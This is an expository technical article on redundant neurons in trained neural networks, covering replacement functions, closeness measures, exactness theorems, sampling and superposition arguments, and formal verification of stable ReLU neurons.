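# Redundant neurons in trained networks: when units can be replaced by simpler functions without changing the output much

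## What it means for a neuron to be redundant

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, comes from one neuron (or unit). The neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would amount to a single linear map.

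A neuron in a trained network is redundant if a simpler function could replace it and leave the network's output the same, or nearly the same. This may be because, on the inputs the network receives in practice, the neuron always outputs zero, uses only a straight part of its activation curve, or duplicates another neuron.

Engineers care about redundant neurons because smaller networks can run on devices with little memory and battery power, such as the phones and embedded circuits mentioned by Lahav and Katz (2021) in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*. Redundancy also matters in interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that many parameters take no part in the computation a network implements and obscure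 the structure of those that do. Redundant neurons can also mislead anyone who compares networks by their patterns of activity. One way to compare them is with similarity matrices, which record how alike a layer's responses are to each pair of inputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, present networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices.

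Engineers compressing a network can retrain it after removing neurons, and they may accept a smaller network that gets the same score by computing a different function. An explanation of the original network, however, has to keep to the function that network computes.

### Neurons and their activation functions

Write x for the list of numbers entering a layer. A neuron with weights w and bias b first computes its pre-activation,

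z = w·x + b,

and then applies an activation function to z. The next layer receives the result multiplied by the neuron's output weights.

The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at zero, so a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation never changes sign is exactly linear. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced a smooth alternative, GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is about −0.16 at z = −1 and about 2.996 at z = 3. Its curve approaches zero on the far left and the line y = z on the far right, but no stretch of it is perfectly straight. Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), has much the same shape. Neurons with these smooth activations can be "always off" or "always linear" only approximately, so applying either label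 requires choosing a threshold.

Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, of which SwiGLU has become the standard one: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out a single neuron of this type, leaving out biases, as

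a = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x).

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron that is always on is not necessarily linear. If the gate's weighted sum is always large and positive, Swish returns nearly its input, so the neuron computes approximately the product of two linear functions, which is quadratic. The neuron is close to linear only if one of the two factors stays nearly constant.

### What can stand in for a neuron

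The simplest replacement for a neuron's output is zero, which is the same as removing the neuron. A constant is almost as simple, because the next layer's biases can absorb it.

The next replacement is an affine function of the pre-activation, αz + β. This doesn't require a separate unit to compute z, because z is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and can be folded into the weighted sums that later neurons compute. Lahav and Katz show that if v = b_v + Σ c_i·x_i, and a later neuron has the pre-activation u = b_u + c·v plus other terms, then u = (b_u + c·b_v) + Σ c·c_i·x_i plus those same terms. The later neuron can therefore take the inputs x_i directly, and v can be removed.

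For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation ranges from l to h, the right line depends on where zero falls. If l ≥ 0 the replacement is z itself, and if h ≤ 0 it is zero, both without error. If the range straddles zero, Lahav and Katz give the line with the smallest worst-case error. Its slope is h/(h − l), and its largest error is −l·h/(2(h − l)). With l = −0.1 and h = 3 that comes to about 0.05, so a neuron that only just crosses its corner is nearly linear. (A line chosen to minimise the average error will in general be a different one.)

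A neuron is also redundant if it equals a weighted sum of other neurons in its layer. Bushnaq and colleagues express this as a set of coefficients c_j, not all zero, for which Σ c_j·f_j(x) = 0 on every input x in the dataset, where f_j(x) is the activity of neuron j. Such a sum is no simpler to write down than a ReLU, but it needs no extra computation, because the network already computes the other neurons and adjusting their output weights can replace the removed neuron's contribution.

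Low-degree polynomials offer more freedom and suit gated neurons particularly well. Shazeer also tested a "bilinear" layer, a gated layer with no activation function, in which every neuron is exactly quadratic. The loosest kind of replacement is a rule in words, such as "active when the sentence mentions a year". How simple such a rule is depends on the reader, and someone has to turn it back into numbers to test it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its definition of a good interpretation, which is the least complex explanation from which one can reconstruct each component to within a tolerance ε. The paper also distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A replacement that preserves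 only the output is behaviourally faithful but may not be explanatorily faithful.

### A network with four neurons

Take a network with one input, four ReLU neurons and output weights of 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x).

| Neuron | Inputs from 0 to 1 | Inputs from −2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | equals x + 1 | corner at x = −1 |
| ReLU(x − 2) | equals 0 | corner at x = 2 |
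| ReLU(2x) | equals 2x | corner at x = 0 |
| ReLU(x) | equals x | corner at x = 0 |

If inputs always fall in [0, 1], all four neurons are linear and the network computes 4x + 1, so this formula can replace the hidden layer without any error. The formula can be very inaccurate, however, when inputs range over [−2, 3]. At x = −2, it gives −7, while the network outputs 0.

The only simplification that still works on the wider range is merging ReLU(2x) with ReLU(x). Their corners are in the same place, and ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) = 3·ReLU(x) for every real number x. That leaves three neurons, which is the minimum, because f has three corners on [−2, 3] and each ReLU supplies one. The merger is a redundancy of the weights, which anyone can find from the parameters without running the network. The linearity of ReLU(x + 1) was a redundancy of the inputs, which holds only for a stated input distribution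 and may vanish when that distribution changes.

Theiss and colleagues catalogue the redundancies in the weights of networks with one hidden layer. These include duplicates, groups of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel, and groups that add up to a linear function, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Some redundancies depend on the activation function. ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) can be merged into 3·ReLU(x) because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. GELU lacks this property. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that GELU(λx) is a fixed multiple of GELU(x) for all x only when λ = 1. At x = 1, GELU(2x) + GELU(x) is about 2.80, while 3·GELU(x) is about 2.52. Exact copies can be merged under any activation function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes how to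 merge them by keeping one neuron with the shared incoming weights and adding the outgoing weights together.

*Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (McInerney and Burke, 2026) gives three conditions under which a small network has a redundant neuron: an output weight is zero, a pre-activation is constant, or two pre-activations agree up to sign. The paper states the two pre-activation conditions over the observed data points. A pre-activation that is constant across a dataset may well vary on new inputs, so a neuron that is redundant on the dataset may not be redundant in general.

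### How close is close enough

Replacing a neuron in a trained network with a simpler function rarely leaves the output exactly the same, so most claims of redundancy rely on a measure of how close the two outputs are. A neuron can count as redundant under one measure but not under another.

The strictest in common use is worst-case error. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the standard definition: two networks g and h are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if ‖g(x) − h(x)‖ < ε for every x in the set. Mean squared error averages over a dataset instead. Bushnaq and colleagues call it the behavioural loss when the comparison is with the original network,

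L_B = (1/n) Σ ‖f_new(x) − f_original(x)‖²,

and leave the tolerance to the question at hand; they regard a principled choice of cutoff as an open problem. An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs to the four-neuron network, 999 fall in [0, 1] and one is −2. Replacing the network by 4x + 1 then produces a mean squared error of only 0.049 and a worst-case error of 7.

For a classifier, one may care only about the predicted label. Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the original and modified networks choose the same label, and it can stay high even when the scores behind those labels change considerably. In an example from Lahav and Katz, replacing a neuron with zero changes the scores for two labels from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, but the first label still scores higher.

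Accuracy is an even weaker test, because it compares each network with the right answers, not with the other network. Suppose a network sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets photographs 1 and 2 wrong, while its simplified version gets 3 and 4 wrong. Both score 80%, but they disagree on four of the ten photographs. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) point out that matching accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for matching the function, and they instead count how many predicted labels stay the same.

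A compressed network can keep nearly the same accuracy while many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed language models with six schemes that store numbers in fewer bits. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The switches nearly cancelled out, partly because wrong answers win by narrower margins than right ones, so a small disturbance overturns them more often. Replacing neurons is a different change, but nearly unchanged accuracy would hide switched answers in the same way.

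Perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average prediction loss, can also stay the same when the predictions change. For example, two models might predict a text of two tokens (the units of text a language model predicts) from a vocabulary of only two. One model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have a perplexity of 2.5, but they favour different tokens at both positions.

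The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the cancellation by comparing the two predicted distributions directly. At each position it equals Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v)), where p is the original model's distribution over tokens v and q is the simplified model's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and in the two-token example it is about 0.83 at each position. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and found that the number of changed top choices grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, at a rate that varies fourfold between models and texts. The share of changed choices tracked total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between p and q, almost one for one. Because the rate for KL divergence varies, it can rank simplifications of one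 model on one text fairly well but is unreliable for comparing results from different papers.

### Many neurons at once, and one input at a time

If two neurons are identical, either can be removed as long as its output weights are added to the other's, but removing both loses what they computed. Each neuron is therefore redundant on its own, but the two are not redundant together. For this reason, the number of individually redundant neurons does not show how much smaller the network could be.

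Whether even a single neuron is redundant depends on what replaces it. In an example from Casper and colleagues, two identical neurons with activity u have output weights 50 and −49, so together they contribute u. Merging them into one neuron with weight 1 changes nothing. Deleting the first leaves −49u and deleting the second leaves 50u, so both would appear vital in a test that only deletes neurons.

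Neurons can also be more redundant together than they are individually. Neither ReLU(x) nor ReLU(−x) is linear around zero, but their difference is x. The same can happen with approximate replacements. On [−2, 3], the best lines for ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 2) each have a worst-case error of 0.4, and adding the two lines gives an error of 0.8 in the sum. A single line fitted to the sum, x + 1.5, has an error of only 0.5. Lahav and Katz warn that the best replacement for each neuron need not be the best for the network. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set of neurons whose removal preserves a given share of labels is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so they removed random sets instead.

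Each of these replacements uses the same function in place of the neuron on every input. A network can also save a great deal of computation by skipping whichever neurons output zero on a given input, even if none of them is redundant. In the four-neuron network, every neuron outputs zero at x = −1.5, only ReLU(x + 1) is active at x = −0.5, and all four are active at x = 2.5. With inputs spread evenly over [−2, 3], 45% of the neurons' outputs are zero on average, but no neuron outputs zero on every input. This share of zero outputs is called the activation sparsity.

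On any single input, a ReLU neuron is trivially simple, since it outputs either zero or its own pre-activation. The hard part is knowing which, and the nonlinearity determines that. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) draws the same distinction for weights, between freedom to change parameters across the whole data distribution and directions that can be removed only on some inputs. Lahav and Katz take a middle course, dividing the input range into small regions and simplifying a separate copy of the network for each. The replacements within each copy are fixed, but choosing the copy still requires checking the input first.

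## Mathematical arguments for and against redundancy

### Exact redundancy

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, mathematicians have a complete list of the ways a neuron can be exactly redundant. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that rises from −1 to 1. With a single input x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σ a_i·tanh(b_i·x + c_i),

where neuron i has incoming weight b_i, bias c_i and output weight a_i. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a network with fewer neurons can compute the same function for every x if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

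- some output weight a_i is zero;
- some incoming weight b_i is zero, so that the neuron's output is constant;
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias;
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

It is easy to show that a neuron can be removed under each of these conditions. In the last case, for example, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so one neuron can replace both if its output weight is the difference of theirs. The hard part of the theorem is proving that a tanh neuron is never an exact combination of others unless one of these conditions holds.

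In the network f(x) = 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(0·x + 2), the last neuron always outputs about 0.96 and the other two merge into −tanh(x + 1), so one neuron and an output bias are enough. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, turns this procedure into an algorithm that always finds the smallest equivalent network. It folds constant neurons into the output bias, sorts the others by weight and bias, merges the matches, and deletes any merged neuron whose output weights have cancelled. The algorithm is fast even for very wide layers.

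However, the algorithm will almost never find anything to remove in a network with random weights. Each of Sussmann's conditions is an equation, and random draws from a continuous distribution satisfy such an equation with probability zero. An earlier paper by the same author, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, describes reducible parameters as a "vanishing minority", but adds that training does not draw parameters at random and might favour reducible ones. Benning (2025) gives some support to this caution in a chapter of *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* written with Steffen Dereich. They prove that, for squared error and a random target function, some reducible networks have a gradient of exactly zero with positive probability. They construct one by splitting a neuron in a smaller network with zero gradient into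 two copies that share the output weight. Gradient descent would stay at such a point, but the theorem does not show whether training ever reaches one.

ReLU networks have more kinds of exact redundancy, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) gives the full conditions for one hidden layer. Suppose the network contains three pairs of neurons, and the two neurons in each pair bend in the same place but face opposite ways. Each pair s·ReLU(z) + t·ReLU(−z) equals (s + t)·ReLU(z) − t·z. The three −t·z terms add up to a single linear function, which two ReLUs can represent, so five neurons can replace the six. In general, one hidden layer needs at most one neuron for each distinct place where the function bends, plus two more.

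In deeper ReLU networks, a neuron can be exactly redundant without its weights taking special values. Consider a neuron in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. The ReLUs below it pass on only non-negative numbers, so it always outputs zero, and would still do so if its weights changed slightly. If signs are random, this happens once in 16 cases for a neuron with three incoming weights and a bias, but almost never for one with a hundred incoming weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, studied a broader class of parameter changes that preserve the function, beyond reordering neurons and rescaling their weights. They call these hidden symmetries. In their experiments on freshly initialised networks, the chance of having hidden symmetries rose towards 1 with greater depth and fell towards 0 with greater width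 and more inputs.

The arguments so far concern agreement on every possible input. Benning also considers agreement on the support of the input distribution, roughly the region where inputs can fall. A network is redundant in this sense if some neuron has no outgoing weight or equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the others for every input in the support. Benning proves that every such network has a smaller counterpart with identical outputs on the support. The proof removes these neurons one at a time, adjusting the remaining output weights and the output bias, until the network is no longer redundant. The order of removal can affect which network remains.

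Restricting the inputs to a region can make a ReLU neuron exactly linear, as in the four-neuron network. With tanh neurons, the restriction creates no new exact redundancies if the region contains even a small open ball. Tanh is analytic, and an analytic relation that holds on a ball holds everywhere, so Sussmann's conditions apply unchanged.

In a finite dataset, neurons can appear redundant just because there are too few inputs. If someone records 5,000 neurons on 1,000 inputs, each neuron yields a list of 1,000 numbers, and at most 1,000 such lists can be linearly independent. At least 4,000 neurons are therefore exact linear combinations of the rest, whatever the network has learned, and most of these combinations will not hold on a new input. An exact dependence is evidence of redundancy only when there are many more inputs than neurons.

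### Why the exact theorems settle so little

Sussmann's theorem implies that computing tanh(x) + tanh(1.001x) exactly requires two tanh neurons. But 2·tanh(1.0005x), which uses only one, differs from this sum by less than a millionth at every x. A network can thus be irreducible in the exact sense even when a network with one fewer neuron would give almost the same output.

Farrugia-Roberts tries to capture approximate redundancy with the proximate rank, the smallest number of neurons needed to compute the same function as some network whose parameters all lie within ε of the given ones. Because nearby parameters give similar functions, a network with a low proximate rank is approximately compressible, but an approximately compressible network can have a high proximate rank. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron tanh(x + 5) stays between 0.9999 and 1, so a constant can replace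 it almost perfectly. But its incoming weight is 1, far from the zero that Sussmann's condition for a constant neuron requires.

The proximate rank is also hard to compute. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether it lies below a given number is NP-complete. The proof constructs networks in which sorting similar neurons into as few groups as possible would solve an arbitrary logic puzzle. I don't think this is bad news for ordinary networks, since such puzzles are deliberately difficult and a fast greedy method already gives an upper bound.

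 Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how far the compressibility that engineers observe comes from closeness to reducible parameters.

### One ReLU neuron on typical inputs

A more direct approach is to calculate the average error of a replacement. The previous section gave the worst-case error of a line, which matters most for formal verification. Suppose the pre-activation z of a ReLU neuron follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, a reasonable first guess for a sum of many terms. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ, as before, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

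The constant with the smallest mean squared error is the neuron's average activity,

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ) + φ(μ),

and the error it leaves is the variance of ReLU(z). Since E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + 1)Φ(μ) + μφ(μ), this variance is

V = (μ² + 1)Φ(μ) + μφ(μ) − (μΦ(μ) + φ(μ))².

For the best line αz + β, the slope is the covariance of z and ReLU(z), divided by the variance of z, which is 1. The product z·ReLU(z) always equals ReLU(z)², so

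α = E[ReLU(z)²] − μ·E[ReLU(z)] = Φ(μ).

The slope is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. The line has to pass through the point given by the mean input and mean output, so its intercept is β = φ(μ). The remaining error is V − Φ(μ)².

| Mean μ | Neuron fires on | Best constant | Its squared error | Best line | Its squared error | Variance the line leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
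| −2 | 2.3% of inputs | 0.008 | 0.0057 | 0.023z + 0.054 | 0.0052 | 91% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.5z + 0.399 | 0.091 | 27% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.008 | 0.960 | 0.977z + 0.054 | 0.0052 | 0.5% |

The line makes exactly the same absolute error at μ = 2 and μ = −2 because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), which means that a neuron that is nearly always on is a straight line plus a neuron that is nearly always off. The two cases differ only in the variance to be explained, which is about 170 times larger at μ = 2.

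A rarely firing neuron therefore looks almost entirely nonlinear by the share of variance explained, and almost irrelevant by absolute error. Replacing it with zero gives an average error of only 0.0058, hardly more than replacing it with the best line. But this error comes from only a few inputs. When the neuron fires, on about one input in 44, its activity averages 0.37, so with an output weight of 10 it adds an average of 3.7 to a later sum. Whether that matters depends on what happens on those inputs, which neither average measures.

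The result also depends on z being normally distributed. For any distribution symmetric around zero, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and the two terms are uncorrelated. The share of the variance that a line leaves unexplained is then Var|z| / (Var z + Var|z|), which can be anywhere from zero to one half. If z takes only the values −1 and 1, a line fits the neuron's output exactly. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, a line leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

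### Adding up a thousand small errors

Suppose an engineer replaces 1,000 neurons, and each replacement adds to the output an error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.01·√1,000, or about 0.32. If they all rise and fall together, the total reaches 10. For N errors of standard deviation s with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the total is

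s·√(N·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

The combined error is 1.05 when ρ = 0.01 and 3.2 when ρ = 0.1. A correlation too weak to notice in any one pair of neurons can triple the combined error.

The kind of replacement affects these correlations. Take two ReLU neurons with μ = 0 whose pre-activations are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.1. If each neuron is replaced by its best constant, the errors have a correlation of about 0.076. If each is replaced by its best line, the correlation is only about 0.009, because the lines capture most of what the neurons have in common. For 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with these pairwise correlations, the total is 2.8 with constants and about 1 with lines.

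Output weights matter as much, because correlated errors partly cancel when the weights have mixed signs and add up when they have the same sign. A nonzero average error is worse, since its total effect grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but correcting the output bias removes it. Some inputs also cause errors in many neurons at once. An unusually large input vector, for instance, pushes many pre-activations far from zero, where the lines for μ = 0 all err in the same direction.

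In a deep network, the combined error must also pass through the later layers. A worst-case calculation multiplies it by the most that each layer could stretch any vector, so ten layers that can each double a vector's length could make the error 1,024 times larger. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-19, an image classifier, on small photographs and injected Gaussian noise into one layer at a time, 10% as large as that layer's input. The effect was much milder than the worst case, and the noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal as it passed through the later layers.

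Suppose a layer with 100 inputs preserves the one direction that carries the signal and shrinks the other 99 tenfold. Random noise spreads over all 100 directions and comes out at about 14% of its original size, but an error that points along the signal direction comes out at full size. Errors can therefore accumulate gently or disastrously, depending on whether they line up with each other and with the directions that later layers preserve.

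Arora and colleagues use this stability to prove a compression theorem. They describe each weight matrix by a limited number of random projections, which makes the error behave much like Gaussian noise. If the network is stable enough, its outputs on the training inputs change by at most a chosen fraction. The theorem requires, among other things, that each layer carries real activity much better than random noise, that ReLUs do not shrink the activity too much, and that the layers respond almost linearly to small disturbances. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they estimate that several later layers of VGG-19 need only about 1% to 3% of their nominal parameters. For two of the earlier layers, the estimate is several times the actual number of parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee any compression there.

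This is good evidence that trained layers tolerate a lot of error, but only indirect evidence that neurons are redundant. The method shortens the description of the weights and leaves every neuron in place. It also deliberately randomizes its errors, whereas the error from replacing a neuron is a fixed function of the input and may lie in directions that strongly affect the output.

### Keeping a sample of the neurons

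Another argument shows that a small sample of neurons can approximate the whole network. It is due to the mathematician Bernard Maurey, and Andrew Barron applied it to neural networks in 1993. Suppose a network's output f is the average of N neurons' outputs, each with a root-mean-square of at most B over the inputs. If we pick k neurons at random, allowing repeats, and average their outputs instead, the expected value of the result is f and the expected squared error is at most B²/k. At least one choice of k neurons must have a squared error no larger than the expected one, so some network of at most k neurons has a root-mean-square error of at most B/√k. With B = 1, 400 neurons are enough for an error of 0.05, regardless of how many neurons the original has.

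A real layer computes a weighted sum, and the weights can be negative. One can still sample neurons in proportion to the size of their output weights, but the error bound becomes C·B/√k, where C is the sum of the absolute output weights. This bound can be too weak to be useful. Suppose 10,000 neurons have independent activities with mean zero and variance 1, and output weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1, but C is 100, so even k = 10,000 guarantees only an error of 1, which is as large as the output. Choosing the neurons more carefully would not solve the problem, because the neurons that are kept carry no information about those removed. Keeping any 9,000 still leaves an error of 0.32. Sampling works when many neurons contribute to a common average, but not when the output is the small remainder left after many unrelated contributions mostly cancel.

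If only the predicted label matters, sampling can remove more. Arora and colleagues consider a linear classifier with a weight vector c of length 1, inputs of length 1, and a margin γ, meaning that every training input scores at least γ on the correct side of zero. They independently set each weight c_i to γ²/(8c_i) with probability 8c_i²/γ² and to zero otherwise. Each weight keeps the same average, and about 8/γ² weights stay nonzero, or 800 at a margin of 0.1. For any fixed input, the probability that the score changes by γ or more is at most 1/8, so most labels stay the same even though the scores can change.

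A less crude method than random sampling is to start from an empty network and repeatedly add whichever neuron of the large network lowers the loss most, as Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020) do in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*. Their analysis covers networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average of neurons, with bounded data and an activation function with bounded values and slope. After n steps, the squared-error loss exceeds the best that any weighted average of the original neurons could achieve by at most a constant times 1/n. This is the same rate as for random sampling, whose error of 1/√n becomes 1/n when squared. The procedure can pick a neuron more than once, which amounts to changing its output weight, as *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out.

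Ye and colleagues also prove a faster rate, 1/n², for sufficiently large networks. This rate requires that some weighted average of the neurons can fit the training data perfectly, even after any small change to the labels. Roughly, there must be more independent neurons than data points. In a simulation with 1,000 neurons, the losses followed the faster rate.

These guarantees concern the loss on the training labels. To compare the subnetwork with the original function, we can use the large network's outputs as the labels instead. The large network is an average of its neurons, so the best achievable loss is then zero, and the 1/n guarantee applies to the distance from the original function on the training inputs. The faster guarantee also holds for untrained networks with suitable random weights. Small subnetworks of this kind therefore exist partly because the network is wide, and we learn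 little about what training has done by finding one.

### Superposition

The main theoretical reason to expect little redundancy is superposition, an idea that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explored in small artificial networks in 2022. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a French word. If most features are absent from most inputs, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. The features then interfere with each other only when several are present at once.

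In a simplified model that ignores the activation function, a layer of 1,000 neurons holds 10,000 features. Each present feature adds 1/√1,000 or −1/√1,000 to every neuron, in its own random pattern of signs. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the amount that feature would add to it, then summing the results. The reading is about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent, but each other present feature adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. With 20 features present, the noise in an absent feature's reading has a standard deviation of 0.14. If any reading above 0.5 counts as a detection, a typical input produces about 2 false detections among the 10,000 features.

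Each neuron in this layer contributes very little, but none is redundant. Deleting one changes each reading by only a thousandth of its strength. Deleting 100 and rescaling the readings raises the noise to 0.15 and doubles the false detections to about 4. Deleting 500 raises the noise to 0.2 and produces about 62 false detections.

The noise in this example shrinks as 1/√k with the number of neurons k, just as the error does in the sampling argument. The two arguments differ in how much error they assume the network can tolerate. Sampling can reduce the number of neurons if the network has spare precision, but the same error does damage if the network has already used that precision to fit in more features.

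Superposition is also a reason to be careful about replacing rarely firing neurons with linear functions. A ReLU with a negative bias can block weak interference and let only strong signals through. Its output is zero most of the time, so a line fitted to its average behaviour would have a small absolute error. But the line would pass on a little of the interference that the ReLU blocks, and these small amounts can add up across thousands of such neurons. Experiments are needed to determine how full the layers of trained networks are.

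### Counting free parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues study redundancy through a network's parameters. They use the behavioural loss, which measures how far a changed network's outputs are from the original's, and consider the volume of all parameter settings whose loss stays below ε. When all N parameters affect the outputs, this volume ordinarily grows as ε^(N/2). Parameters with no effect on the outputs leave the exponent unchanged, so twice the exponent is a natural count of the parameters that do have an effect, which they call the effective parameter count.

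The effective count depends on the tolerance. In one of their examples, a single parameter w has the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. For c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. If the tolerance is well below 0.0002, the squared term dominates and the effective count is 1; if it is well above, the fourth-power term dominates and the count is one half.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect a low count because of singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which different parameters can give the same function. According to this theory, learning favours solutions surrounded by a large volume of equally good ones. The researchers acknowledge that its predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss, and that real networks need an extension of the theory.

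They identify three structures that leave parameters free to vary. One is linear dependence among the activities in a layer. If the next layer has 4,000 neurons, each such dependence leaves 4,000 weights free and also lets one neuron be disconnected. The packed layer above has no such dependence, because 10,000 random patterns make the activity vary in all 1,000 directions by comparable amounts. Real layers will have directions in which the activity varies only slightly, and whether these can be removed depends on the next layer's weights. If one neuron has activity u and another u + 0.01v, output weights of −100 and 100 amplify their small difference into v.

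Another source is dependence among the gradients that flow back to a layer. The simplest case is a dead neuron, where small changes to the pre-activation don't affect the output for any input in the data. The remaining source is a set of ReLU neurons that switch on and off together. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data, then ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so one neuron can replace the two if later neurons use only this sum. If later neurons use both values separately, neither neuron can be removed, but the weights around them can still change in coordinated ways without affecting the output, so a network can have many free parameters even when few of its neurons are removable.

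## Neurons proved redundant by formal verification

A neuron that outputs zero on every sample input might still be active on a new one. Formal verification can rule this out for a given range of inputs. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a statement, and either proves that the statement holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it fails. To find redundant neurons, engineers use it to check statements such as "this neuron always outputs zero".

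### How a solver proves that a neuron never switches

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer has the neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its second has

c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5) and d = ReLU(a + b + 1).

Whether c fires depends on the size of a + b. This sum equals |x|, which is at most 1, so c always outputs zero. A crude estimate would not show this, because it uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1 and ignores that they are never large together. It therefore allows a sum of up to 2, which would make c fire.

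A solver can find this out by treating the network as a set of equations and inequalities. The usual method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation y and output h, the constraints are

y = h − g, 0 ≤ h ≤ M·z, 0 ≤ g ≤ M·(1 − z), z = 0 or 1,

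where M is at least as large as y can get in either direction. If z = 1, then g is zero and the neuron outputs y. If z = 0, the output is zero and y cannot be positive. The solver looks for the largest and smallest values of y that any input in the range can produce. A neuron whose largest pre-activation is at most zero is always off, and one whose smallest is at least zero is always on.

With n neurons that might switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. To avoid trying them all, the solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its maximum is never below the true one. In the example, with M = 1, the constraints then imply a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a + b ≤ 1 and c can never fire. When the relaxed answer is inconclusive, the solver fixes one z at 0 and then at 1, and solves the relaxed problem again in each case.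 This can take exponential time. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) prove in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard.

The neuron d is always on, because its pre-activation is at least 1, so it equals a + b + 1. Since c is always 0, a network output of 3c + 2d + 1 can be rewritten as 2a + 2b + 3, which needs neither c nor d. Removing both neurons adds no error, because each equals its replacement exactly throughout the range. For the same reason, stable neurons are always jointly redundant.

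### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz look for stable neurons and three looser kinds of redundancy. A neuron is phase-redundant if its pre-activation stays on one linear piece of the activation function, which for a ReLU neuron means it is stable.

A forward-redundant neuron may switch on and off, but replacing it with a linear function changes only some intermediate layers, and the effect cancels before the output. For example, suppose y = ReLU(x) feeds the neurons ReLU(y + 1) and ReLU(y + 2), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always −1, so y can be replaced with zero, even though this changes both neurons.

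A neuron is relaxed-redundant if a line can approximate it to within a chosen error. For a pre-activation that ranges from l to h and crosses zero, the best line has the worst-case error given earlier, −l·h/(2(h − l)). It lies below the ReLU by this amount at both ends of the range and above it by the same amount at zero, so any other line has a larger error at one or more of those three points.

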